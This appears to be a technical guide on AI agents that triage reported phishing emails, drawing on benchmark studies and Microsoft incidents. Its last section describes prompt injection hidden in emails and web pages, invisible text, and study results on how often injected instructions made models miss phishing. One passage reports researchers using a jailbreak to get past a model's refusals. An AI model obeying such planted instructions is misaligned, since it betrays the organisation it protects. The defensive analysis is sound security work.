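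Older automatic rules can close a report before the agent examines it. Defender has "tuning" rules that resolve alerts of a chosen type, and one built-in rule resolves reports of suspicious email. The agent skips resolved alerts, so Microsoft tells customers to turn this rule off. Setup is supposed to disable built-in rules of this kind, but administrators have to find any custom ones themselves. An organisation may also have rules that nobody there chose, because Microsoft activated rules for low-severity Office 365 alerts on 5 February 2026 for customers who had not opted out (Microsoft, *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues*, 2026). Before relying on the agent, a team should report a test email and confirm that the agent, rather than a rule, handled it.

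### What a high closure rate implies

When Microsoft launched the agent in 2025, it said that the agent typically clears over 95% of submissions. An agent can close 95% of reports without missing an attack only if no more than one report in 20 is malicious. At the base rate in Bono's sample, 881 of every 1,000 reports are harmless, so an agent that closed 950 would close at least 69 of the 119 attacks, however accurate it was. If a team's closure rate is well above its own share of harmless reports, the agent is closing attacks.

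When Microsoft announced general availability in November 2025, it said the agent identified 6.5 times more malicious alerts. Bono's figure was for attacks found per minute of analysts' time, not the total found.

Since May 2026, Microsoft has given agents a larger role in its security products. In *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the company released a platform of coordinated security agents in November, including four for defence. Antipov reports that the Triage Agent takes on about 80% of Defender alerts, which measures its workload, not its accuracy. New preview features in Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) include audit logs for automation and 90 days of built-in data retention, both useful to a team revisiting an old closure.

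### ALERT-BENCH: five ways to investigate an alert

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, provides the most detailed public evidence on how agents come to close alerts about real attacks. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded computer activity through a working alert system. The agent receives one alert, decides what to search for in the surrounding logs, and then closes or escalates the alert.

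The alerts came from networks and host computers, not emails, and the main test used a single recorded scenario. A staged attack produced 225 of the 1,247 alerts. All but five of these came from an attacker probing a web server by guessing directory names or looking for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. The harmless alerts included hundreds of successful sign-ins to a mail server.

The researchers compared five ways of organising the work of one model, GPT-4.1. Some of the counts below were calculated from the study's published scores.

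| Approach | How it reaches a decision | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
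| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification missed the most despite processing more than six times as much text per alert. The approaches often missed different attacks. Escalating every alert that at least one approach flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks and raised 143 false alarms.

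### How the agents came to close real attacks

The agents treated empty searches as evidence of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Some attacks may be harder to search for and to recognise, so the empty results may not have caused all of this difference.

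Even so, empty searches were a poor reason to close an alert. Across the five approaches, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole set, so an alert closed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. Most of these closures were correct only because most alerts were harmless.

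Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions at the review stage but made 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification caught 67 attacks, down from 121. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent found no new record before changing its decision. Telling the model to "double-check before closing" may therefore add little protection if it only rereads the same evidence.

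The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. The number of searches differed by at most 25% in either direction, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches with results before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. An analyst re-examines escalated alerts, so closing an alert should require stronger evidence than escalating it.

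### The redesign with a challenger and a judge

The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among four components. An investigator chooses the searches and proposes a verdict, citing the evidence for it. A plain program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. A challenger receives the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the investigator's reasoning, and checks for contradictions or missing evidence. A judge then closes the alert, escalates it or returns it for another round of searches. As described earlier, the judge is instructed not to close an alert merely because the searches found no other suspicious events.

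On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches. Because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks, nearly all the extra alerts analysts received were real. AIDA averaged 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds.

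The challenger and judge contributed less to the fall in misses than the design suggests. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's verdicts, all of them false alarms, and left its verdicts on the attacks unchanged. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* also reports a smaller test with 54 attacks, in which the investigator working alone caught 50, as many as the full system. It processed less than a fifth as much text but raised five false alarms instead of one. The improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come from the investigator's instructions, which treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm and tell it to try other searches when the first ones return little.

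Those instructions also suit the test unusually well, because nearly all the attacks in it were scans and the instructions include a reminder that the alert itself may contain the only sign of a scan. The researchers had refined the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording from the same collection, AIDA still caught 19 of 20 attacks, with two false alarms. In the one miss, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once and found nothing but the original alert. The challenger and judge therefore had no further evidence to review, and they accepted the closure.

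AIDA's F1 score also depended on the model, at 0.95 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B and 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes even without a redesign. For phishing, the lessons about empty searches and self-review are more useful than the 3.1% figure, which could be much higher or lower on email.

### SIABench: judging an alert with the evidence supplied

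Agents do much better when they don't have to find the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes SIABench, which includes 135 network alerts, 55 of them real attacks. Each alert came with a recording of the relevant traffic, and the agent had to decide whether the alert was true or false. The last column shows what would happen if a system closed every alert that the model judged false.

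| Model | Real attacks recognised | False alerts recognised | Attacks among closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 of 55 | 80 of 80 | 3 of 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 of 55 | 73 of 80 | 1 of 74 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 of 55 | 68 of 80 | 4 of 72 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 of 55 | 46 of 80 | 8 of 54 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have closed fewer attacks. The difference is only two alerts and could be chance, but it shows why a team choosing a model to close reports should compare how many attacks each one misses rather than overall accuracy. The results don't contradict ALERT-BENCH, because the two tests used different models and SIABench removed the step where most problems arose. A phishing agent does some of each kind of work, since it is given the reported email but has to look up the sender's history, the other recipients and what people did after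 opening the message.

Jajodia and colleagues also found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped with a policy-violation error, and they used a jailbreak prompt to make it finish. A company running a live security system should send the report to an analyst whenever the model refuses, times out or returns an unreadable answer, rather than use a jailbreak.

### A closure rule for reported emails

These findings suggest that the system should close an email report only when every check in this table has produced a result that supports closure.

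| Check | Supports closure | Sends the report to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The domain belongs to the organisation named in the message, and the sender checks pass | A mismatch, a new domain or a failed lookup |
| Content | The system opened every link and read every attachment, and found nothing suspicious | A blank page, a CAPTCHA, a locked file or a suspicious request |
| Recipients | Working logs show that nobody clicked or replied | A click, a reply or a gap in the logs |
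| Related reports | No similar message is malicious or awaiting review | A match with either |
| Explanation | A specific fact accounts for the message, such as a newsletter subscription | "No signs of phishing found" |

An empty search supports closing a report only if the system can show that the search would have found any evidence that existed. For example, if a search of the click log returns nothing, the system should confirm that the log contains other clicks from the same mailboxes in the same period. A clean reputation does not support closure when a domain is new, because reputation services may not have flagged it yet.

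A second model can review proposed closures, but it should see the evidence without the first model's reasoning. It should be able to keep a report open but not to close one that the first model escalated. This loses some of the benefit of AIDA's judge, whose corrections all removed false alarms, but it prevents the kind of damage that Chain-of-Verification caused.

Some reports should go to an analyst whatever the verdict:

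- **Someone clicked, replied, opened an attachment or called a number in the message.** The attacker may already have a password, and a fake sign-in page may have disappeared by the time the agent visits it. The system should check the logs for clicks and replies, because employees don't always mention them.
- **A recipient has privileged access.** This includes system administrators, executives and anyone who can approve payments.
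- **The message asks for money or changes how somebody gets paid.** Invoices, new bank details and gift-card requests all count, and so does a notice of a charge with a number to ring to dispute it.

The threshold formula from earlier shows why a confident verdict is not enough to close these reports unread. If an analyst's ten minutes cost $7 and a miss would cost $50,000, closing a report unread makes sense only when the probability of an attack is below 0.014%, or about one in 7,100. Of the alerts AIDA closed, 0.7% were attacks, which is about 50 times that threshold.

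These exceptions reduce the time that automation saves. If they covered 15% of the 881 closures in the earlier example, a share chosen only for illustration, analysts would have 132 more reports to read, which would take 22 hours at ten minutes each. A team should count how many past reports fall into each class before it adopts the rule. It should also define the classes narrowly enough that a shop's advertisement doesn't count as a payment request.

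A product may not offer these exceptions as a setting. Microsoft documents switches that turn its agent on or off by alert type, but all employee-reported emails share one type. An analyst could give the agent feedback that certain payment requests are phishing, but the agent uses feedback as supporting evidence, so this doesn't guarantee that a report stays open. A separate automated step that reopens closed reports in the protected classes would be more dependable.

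### Reopening closed reports

The system should reopen a closed report when new evidence suggests the message may be malicious. When an analyst finds a malicious message, the system should immediately search the closed reports for the same sender, domain, link, attachment, phone number or bank account, and reopen any that match. It should also reopen a report if someone later clicks on the message or a new warning appears about its domain. Reopened reports should go to an analyst, since the agent that closed them may repeat its mistake.

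Speed matters because a phishing campaign can spread within a single shift. Microsoft (2026) describes a recent one that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes, whereas a comparable campaign a year earlier lasted about two weeks. A nightly search for related reports would be far too late for the faster campaign.

To reopen closed reports, the system has to store the details it will later need to match, including text and numbers from attachments. Somebody also has to recognise at least one message in the campaign as phishing. If the agent makes the same mistake on every copy, nothing triggers the search, so the team has to audit closed reports regularly to find the error.

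### One ambiguous invoice

Suppose an office manager reports an email from a cleaning company. The attached PDF is an invoice for $4,180 for carpet cleaning, with a bank account and a phone number. She doesn't remember the job. The email passes every sender check, the domain is nine years old, and there are no links. The model estimates a 4% probability of phishing.

An agent without a closure rule could easily close this report. It finds no bad reputation for the domain, no other recipients and no suspicious wording, and might conclude that the email is "consistent with a routine supplier invoice". But a hijacked supplier account would produce the same results. The agent also finds no earlier mail from the company, but it has searched only the office manager's mailbox, and a colleague may normally arrange the cleaning. Its search for the company in the list of approved suppliers times out.

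Under the rule, the report goes to an analyst because it involves a request for money. It would also fail the sender and explanation checks, since the supplier lookup failed and no specific fact shows that the company owes this bill. Even at 4%, the review is worthwhile because the expected loss is about $167 and the analyst's time costs about $7.

The analyst asks the facilities team whether anyone ordered the cleaning, and compares the bank account in the PDF with the one in the payment system. Someone did order it, but the account numbers don't match. The analyst calls the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the PDF, and learns that somebody has broken into the supplier's mailbox.

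The analyst marks the email as malicious, and the system searches the closed reports for the same sender. It finds one from the previous week about an email from the supplier's address, which asked a facilities employee for the name of the person who approved invoices. The agent had closed that report because the supplier was on the approved list and had often written to the employee before. The system reopens the report, and the analyst finds that the employee answered the question the day after the agent closed it.

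## Responding to confirmed phishing: which actions to automate

Once an analyst or a model confirms that a message is phishing, the system can often quarantine it automatically, because a mistake only delays an email. Suspending an account usually needs a person's approval, because a mistaken suspension immediately stops someone from working. Other responses fall between these two. Even actions that are easy to reverse can take a long time to undo. In February 2026, a faulty Microsoft rule quarantined legitimate mail, and the company took more than a week to finish releasing it.

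### Nine actions and the cost of a mistake

The table follows the order of a typical clean-up and assumes that the tools are working normally.

| Action | Purpose | Speed | Cost if wrong | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the message | Keeps the recipient from acting on it | Minutes | A genuine email arrives late | Release it |
| Remove other copies | Protects everyone else who received it | Minutes, sometimes hours | Many people lose a genuine email | Restore it, if the mail system still has it |
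| Block the link or sender | Protects people who still have a copy | Minutes | Staff cannot reach a real site or supplier | Lift the block and release held mail |
| End login sessions | Signs out an intruder | Minutes to an hour, longer in some applications | The user has to sign in again | None needed |
| Reset credentials | Makes a stolen password useless | Immediate for new sign-ins | The user is locked out for a while | Issue a new password |
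| Suspend the account | Stops all use of it | Minutes | The user cannot work | Re-enable it, though the lost time is gone |
| Isolate the device | Cuts malicious software off from the network | Minutes | The user loses most network access | Release it |
| Stop a payment | Keeps money from the attacker | Depends on the bank | A supplier is paid late | Release the payment |
| Notify users | Warns them and finds out who responded | When they read it | Needless worry, and less trust in the next warning | A correction only partly helps |

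### Removing mail and blocking links

Microsoft's email service already has a feature, zero-hour auto purge, that removes some messages after delivery without anyone's approval. It searches only the last 48 hours of delivered mail and does not tell users when it moves a message (Microsoft, *Zero-hour auto purge*). In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would extend the search to the Deleted Items folder, where employees can still open phishing emails they have deleted.

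A second feature finds every message that contains a given malicious link or file. By default, an analyst must approve the action before the messages are removed, but administrators can make removal automatic, as Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)* explains. Groups of more than 10,000 messages still need manual approval. Removal is a "soft" deletion, so an analyst can move the messages back to the inbox for as long as the mailbox's retention settings preserve them. Microsoft still tells customers elsewhere that no such action happens automatically, so administrators should check their own settings.

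According to its product roadmap, last updated in February 2026, Microsoft is extending automatic removal to groups of messages that are merely similar. These groups need more caution than groups that share a malicious file, because they can include genuine notices.

Blocking a link protects people who still have the message after the removal. Microsoft's Safe Links feature checks a link when somebody clicks on it, in Teams and Office applications as well as in email, so a block also affects every genuine message that contains the same link. If the attacker used a shared service such as Google Forms, the team should block the full address of the form, not the whole domain. If the attacker has hijacked a supplier's account, blocking the sender also blocks the supplier's real invoices, so holding that supplier's mail for review does less damage.

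### Why a password reset may not remove an intruder

An attacker who has stolen a session doesn't need the password again. Some fake sign-in pages pass whatever the victim types, including a one-time code, to the real service and keep the token it sends back, a piece of data that proves to an application that the user has already signed in. Changing the password blocks new sign-ins with the old one, but it doesn't necessarily cancel tokens already in use.

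Microsoft's Entra service issues access tokens and refresh tokens. An access token gives access to an application and, according to Microsoft, lasts one hour by default. A refresh token lets the application obtain a new access token without prompting the user. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) advises that revoking refresh tokens prevents renewal, but that access tokens cannot be revoked and have to expire. An intruder may therefore keep access for up to an hour after the refresh tokens are revoked.

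The delay occurs because applications verify a token's signature and contents themselves, without checking with Entra whether the token is still valid, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains. Continuous access evaluation (CAE) shortens the delay. Entra notifies participating applications when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, disables the account or changes the password, and the applications then reject the token. The signal reaches Exchange, SharePoint and Teams within minutes, though it can take about 15, according to Graslie's *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*. Tokens in CAE sessions can last up to 28 hours, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, so an intruder could keep access for much longer than an hour if the signal failed.

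A password reset alone should remove an intruder from the company's email, but perhaps not from an outside payroll or sales application. Microsoft says that most browser-based applications issue their own session token after the user signs in through Entra. The team may have to use the application's own controls to end that session.

Ending sessions without changing the password also leaves the account at risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Right Way to Revoke Access from Entra ID User Accounts* (2023) describes revocation as only a first step, because it just forces the user to sign in again, which an attacker who knows the password may also be able to do. The emergency instructions in Microsoft's *Users Revoke Access* (2026) disable the account first and then revoke its sessions. If the employee needs to keep working, the team can reset the password before revoking the sessions, so that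 the attacker can't sign back in between the two steps. The team still needs to check mailbox rules and authorised applications, as in the storage-warning case. Microsoft's *Automate, investigate, and remediate* lists turning off external mail forwarding among the actions Microsoft's tools can propose.

### Accounts, devices, payments and warnings

Microsoft's attack disruption feature combines signals from email, sign-ins and devices, and can automatically disable a user's account or isolate a computer during an attack. Microsoft reports that the detectors behind these actions have a precision of 99% or higher on production data. This is its own figure, and the feature's recall is unknown. Microsoft first runs new detectors in an audit mode, then releases them gradually.

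An analyst can undo every one of these actions. Isolation also has a time limit and leaves the computer connected to the security services that investigators need, but it may still disrupt the user's work. Trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's article, argues that the main danger is a wrongly isolated user who cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes, and advises writing a procedure for that case before turning on the feature. The procedure should include a phone number the user can call without the isolated laptop.

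Fraudulent payments are best stopped before the money leaves. If the bank account in a confirmed phishing email matches the one on a pending payment, an automatic hold does little harm, since the worst likely result is that a supplier is paid a few hours late. Once the money has gone, the company depends on a recall or a freeze, which recovers only part of it, according to FBI figures.

Users need different messages depending on what they did. Someone who only received the email may need no message once the email has been removed. Someone who clicked needs to be asked directly whether they entered a password, preferably by phone because the attacker may be reading their mail. A warning should not ask anyone to sign in through a link, since criminals imitate such notices. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a worldwide campaign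 whose emails posed as messages about a Microsoft outage.

### When to act without approval

Whether to automate an action depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the action is warranted.
- H is the extra harm an attacker would do while the system waits for approval.
- E is the cost of acting wrongly, up to the moment when somebody reverses the mistake.

Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E. Waiting has an expected cost of p × H, if the approver then makes the right decision. By the same reasoning as the earlier threshold for acting on a report, the system should act at once when:

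p > E ÷ (E + H)

Here H covers only the harm done while waiting for approval, not all the harm from a missed attack. If an approver answers in two minutes, H is small and there is little reason to automate a disruptive action. But H may be most of the total harm if nobody will review the request until Monday.

Reversibility affects E, which is roughly the harm the mistake does per hour multiplied by the hours until somebody corrects it, plus any damage that correction cannot repair, such as a missed bid when a tender invitation is restored after its deadline.

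An automated action must also be based on the probability of the condition that justifies it. Quarantining a message is warranted if it is phishing, but suspending an account is warranted only if an attacker controls it, which requires separate evidence. Even if a model assigns a 99% probability that an email is phishing, that score reveals little about whether the person who clicked on it entered any information.

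### One click in the payroll department

Suppose 40 employees receive a link to a copy of the company's sign-in page. The payroll manager reports it at 10 a.m. She clicked the link but cannot remember whether she entered her password. She has to submit the month's payroll by noon, and an approver would need about 20 minutes to respond. The figures below are invented.

| Action | p | H | E | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting now | Decision |
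|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine all 40 copies | 0.90 | $600 | $50 | $540 | $5 | Automatic |
| End the manager's sessions | 0.30 | $2,000 | $10 | $600 | $7 | Automatic |
| Suspend her account | 0.30 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $300 | $2,800 | Needs approval |

The system immediately quarantines the message and ends the user's sessions. Without ending the sessions or suspending the account, an attacker in the account could do an expected $3,000 of harm in 20 minutes. Ending the sessions prevents $2,000 of that harm, which leaves $1,000 for suspension to prevent. Automating suspension as well would be worthwhile only if the probability that an attacker is in the account were above 80%. Taking the less costly actions early gives the approver time to consider suspension.

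The approver calls the manager and checks the sign-in records. If the records show a sign-in from an unfamiliar country followed by a new forwarding rule, the probability that her account is compromised might rise to 95%. The expected cost of waiting would then be $950, against $200 for suspending her account wrongly, so a system that could read those records should suspend the account without waiting for approval.

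The threshold also depends on the time of day. If the same report came in at midnight and nobody could approve a suspension until eight, waiting might cause $20,000 in harm, and the threshold would fall to about 17%. She would also lose little by being locked out while asleep. A team without a night shift has to choose between paying someone to be on call and letting the system suspend more accounts overnight.

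At Microsoft's stated 99% precision, the expected cost of wrongly suspending her is $40, so suspending her at once would be better than almost any delay. But few customers could confirm that precision from their own experience. After 20 suspensions without a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 suspensions without a mistake.

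### How much time the responders have

Most published response times come from Microsoft. In its promotional page *Disrupting Attacks in Real Time*, Microsoft describes attackers moving to other systems within 72 minutes of a click. Microsoft doesn't specify on the page which attacks it measured, and it sells the product meant to stop them. The triage agent's typical time of 15 minutes also comes from the agent's maker.

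Together, these figures suggest how long an approver can take. If an employee reports a message 20 minutes after clicking, triage takes 15 minutes, and the order to end her sessions takes another 15 to reach every application, that leaves 22 minutes for approval before the attacker starts to spread. If the attacker is using an application that does not receive CAE signals, the access token could last an hour instead of 15 minutes. Access would then end 95 minutes after the click, even with instant approval.

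Removal can also be slower than advertised. In Microsoft Q&A's *ZAP (Zero AutoPurge) quarantined emails* (2023), an administrator reported that 16 copies of a phishing email were still in users' inboxes up to five and a half hours later. The moderator who replied thought this might be expected behaviour. One complaint doesn't establish a typical delay, but it is a good reason to measure how long the last copy takes to disappear, not only the first. Each team should also record how long the last session takes to end, because the average can be acceptable even when one application stays open for hours.

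### Exchange Online incident EX1227432

At 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, began quarantining legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft had updated a rule meant to identify more sophisticated phishing links, and the new version also matched harmless ones. According to Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), the fault ended at 14:00 UTC on 12 February, seven and a half days after it began.

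In a preliminary post-incident report, Microsoft blamed a logic error that flagged thousands of legitimate links, according to a summary of BleepingComputer's *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026). Users were missing email and also could not open those links in Teams. Administrators received warnings that someone had clicked on a potentially malicious link, and Microsoft later confirmed that the warnings were false.

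The repair took longer than Microsoft first expected. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reposts Microsoft's updates from the week. On 5 February Microsoft put the affected links on an allow list, and early the next day it expected new mail to arrive normally. By 7 February some customers were reporting fresh quarantines. On 9 February engineers found a fault in how some links were being unblocked, and they had to fix it before they could release the mail containing those links. Microsoft did not confirm until 12 February that new messages were no longer being caught. BleepingComputer reports that bugs in Microsoft's security signature systems delayed the rollback.

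Microsoft attributed the fault to heuristic detection rules and published no evidence that a machine learning model was responsible. Replacing such a model with rules would not have prevented this incident. Microsoft did not disclose the number of affected users in the preliminary report.

The false click warnings could have done further harm at companies that automated their account responses. If a system ended a user's sessions and reset the password after every malicious-click alert, one faulty link rule would have locked out every employee who clicked on a harmless link it had flagged, and they would all have needed the help desk at once. The quarantine and the click warning would not have corroborated each other, because both came from the same wrong judgement about the link. An action against an account should therefore require evidence independent of the original verdict, such as an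 unfamiliar sign-in.

The incident also shows that quarantine is cheap only if the team notices its mistakes quickly and can correct them. In the payroll example, the $50 cost of wrongly quarantining 40 copies assumes that somebody restores them within an hour. If the mail stayed missing for seven and a half days at $50 an hour, E would be about $9,000. The expected cost of acting at once would then rise from $5 to about $900, more than the $540 cost of waiting.

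### Similar faults in 2025 and 2026

Machine learning models have also caused this kind of fault. Microsoft blamed one for marking Adobe emails as spam for two days in April 2025, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. From 25 April, a model wrongly marked mail from Gmail accounts as spam until Microsoft fixed it in early May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025).

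The September 2025 incident was much closer to EX1227432. An anti-spam service misjudged links that contained other links, so users could not open them in email or Teams. As in EX1227432, administrators received false click alerts. Microsoft identified more than 6,000 affected links on the first day and predicted the repair would take a few more hours, according to its updates collected in IsDown's *Outage in Microsoft 365* (2025). A separate fault then blocked the recovery, and the incident lasted five days.

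TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged Google Search links* (2026) reports that Safe Links blocked Google links for about seven and a half hours on 2 September 2026. BleepingComputer reports that Microsoft again warned administrators to expect false alerts. A similar repair had been needed before, but this one was much faster.

### Limiting the damage from one wrong verdict

Releasing automatic actions gradually limits how many people a bad rule can affect. A company can first run the actions in record-only mode, in which the system logs what it would have removed and analysts compare the log with their own decisions. It can then turn on removal for one department before the rest. Customers cannot stage Microsoft's own filter updates this way, so they have to rely on noticing faults in those updates and recovering from them.

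Every automatic action also needs a limit on its scale. Microsoft's limit of 10,000 messages per group offers little protection to a company with 400 employees, because a group could include many messages from every mailbox without reaching it. A limit per group also fails when a rule wrongly flags many links at once. If a faulty rule flagged 3,000 links and each appeared in five messages, automatic removal could take out 15,000 messages in groups of five. A second limit, on total removals per hour, would stop this. Because a real campaign may also exceed these limits, the system should page someone when it reaches one instead of leaving the remaining messages in a list of pending actions.

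An alarm on quarantine volume can reveal a fault before users complain. emailexpert's *Microsoft Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing* recommends watching for unusual spikes. A wave of real phishing also causes a spike, so the alarm should show who sent the quarantined mail. If much of it comes from people employees have often replied to, a faulty rule is more likely than an attack, though a hijacked supplier account could cause the same pattern on a smaller scale. The team should decide in advance who may switch off the automatic action when the alarm sounds.

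Bulk restoration has to return legitimate mail without the phishing. During the September 2025 incident, Microsoft had to keep malicious messages in quarantine while it released the others, which slowed the work. A team can make this easier by recording which rule or model version caused each removal, so that it can find and recheck every message a faulty rule affected. It should practise restoring a few hundred test messages, because both of the long Microsoft incidents involved a second fault that appeared only during recovery. Retention settings also need to allow for mistakes that are discovered late. If the mail system keeps soft-deleted messages for only seven days and a mistake lasts as long as EX1227432, the system would permanently delete some of them before anyone could restore them.

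Staff need a channel for urgent messages that doesn't depend on their email provider. Teams is a poor substitute for Exchange, since the faulty link rule of February 2026 affected both. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) records that a defect in the company's gateway servers disrupted Exchange Online, Teams and Defender together on 12 November 2026. Customers could therefore have lost email, chat and security tools on the same day, but a printed list of phone numbers for the bank, main suppliers and payroll company would still have worked.

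## When attackers aim at the triage system

Attackers who expect a triage model to read their email can hide instructions for it in the message, or show it different content from what the employee sees. They can also flood the queue with reports to bury a serious one, or submit misleading reports so that the system learns the wrong patterns. Sometimes they need none of these methods, because the company has configured its own filter to let the message in.

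### Instructions hidden in the message

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a language model will process, hoping the model will follow them instead of its operator's. The model receives the operator's instructions and the email it is analyzing as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to identify which part has authority. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation on protecting AI agents that the agents "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions".

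A phisher mostly wants a verdict of "not malicious", but an attacker who manipulates an agent with wide access can do more harm. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of an injection that makes Microsoft's Copilot assistant search a user's mailbox for confidential information and send it out.

In December 2025, Hasan and colleagues published tests of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all of which now have successors. They took 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught and used GPT-4o to reword them in polished business language, which left 189 usable emails. They then added six kinds of injected instruction to each reworded email, one at a time. In a separate test, they added a single blunt instruction to 1,000 phishing emails in their original wording. The table gives the share of phishing emails that each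 model missed.

| Test | Emails | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 189 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Reworded | 189 | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Reworded, with an injected instruction | 1,134 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Original wording, with an injected instruction | 1,000 | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |

Good grammar was a bigger problem for GPT-4o and Claude than injection. Both models were more likely to catch a reworded email when it also contained an injected instruction, probably because text instructing a classifier what to conclude is itself suspicious. Grok's 12.3% miss rate is harder to interpret because the researchers had not limited those 1,000 emails to ones the models had caught, so Grok might have missed some of them anyway. The study's conclusion mentions attack success rates of 10% to 40%, but no miss rate for rewording or injection was above 12.7%.

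Translation into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi raised false alarms, but no model caught fewer phishing emails in translation than in English. The test had only nine phishing emails per language, however, so a model that caught all nine could still miss more than a quarter of phishing emails in that language.

The tests may understate the danger of injection for two reasons. Hasan and colleagues excluded any answer from which they could not extract a clear verdict, so an injection that only confused the model would not count as a success. The tests also measure an average success rate, but an attacker can keep trying new versions of an email until one works. If each version had an independent 1.1% chance of getting past GPT-4o, an attacker who could test 100 versions would have about a 67% chance of finding one that worked, and could then send it to everyone.

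*Clouding the Mirror* (February 2026) studied models that judge phishing websites from their address, code and appearance, and placed prompt injections in the sites themselves. State-of-the-art models were still vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. This matters for any triage agent that opens links, because an attacker can leave the email clean and put the instructions on the page.

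The simplest defence is to instruct the model to treat each email only as content to classify and to ignore any commands in it, as Park and colleagues did when they had GPT-5.1 label their collection of phishing emails. Microsoft (2025) combines such instructions with Spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it, and with a separate injection detector. *Clouding the Mirror* tested a similar combination, in which the system also consults a list of legitimate sites and checks the model's output. This combination reduced the success rate of attacks on several models, but not to zero.

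Since July 2026, Microsoft has been adding prompt injection detection to Defender's email filter for customers on its higher-priced plans. When the filter detects an injection, it classes the email as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it before an AI assistant can process it. Microsoft's notice gives no error rates. It describes attacks that steal information or expose an assistant's instructions, but not attempts to change a triage verdict.

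The clearest sign of an injection is text addressed to software instead of to the reader. Another is an explanation from the triage system that repeats the email's assurances, for example that somebody has already checked it. A report with either sign should go to an analyst. This will cause some false alarms, since a security newsletter may quote an injection to warn people about it.

### When the employee and the model see different things

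An email can carry both a plain and a formatted version of its text. Mail programs normally display the formatted version, so a model that reads the plain one may be classifying a message that nobody saw. The formatted version can also contain invisible text, which an attacker can use to dilute suspicious wording with harmless sentences or to hide an injection. Park and colleagues note that phishing emails routinely include such text to evade detection, and they removed what they could identify before their analysis.

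Sometimes the employee also sees a request that the model misses. As described earlier, the request is often in a PDF. In the same collection, images with readable content supplied a missing theme or request in about half of the comparable cases.

Some attackers hide malicious content under more layers. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) for the second quarter describes a campaign that delivered malicious software through email files nested inside other emails, calendar invitations and a redirect through Microsoft's own sign-in service. A scanner that checked only the first layer would have found little that looked suspicious.

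A system can detect a mismatch by rendering the email and reading the text from the image, as PiMRef does, then comparing that text with the text in the underlying code. A large difference is a warning sign but not proof, because web designers also hide text for good reasons, such as providing descriptions for blind readers who use screen readers. The verdict should therefore rest on what the employee could see, with the hidden text kept as separate evidence. If including the hidden text changes the model's verdict, an analyst should decide.

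Rendering does not help when a page changes after the scan or shows scanners harmless content. The closure rule partly addresses this by sending blank pages and CAPTCHAs to an analyst.

### A real outage and a false notice

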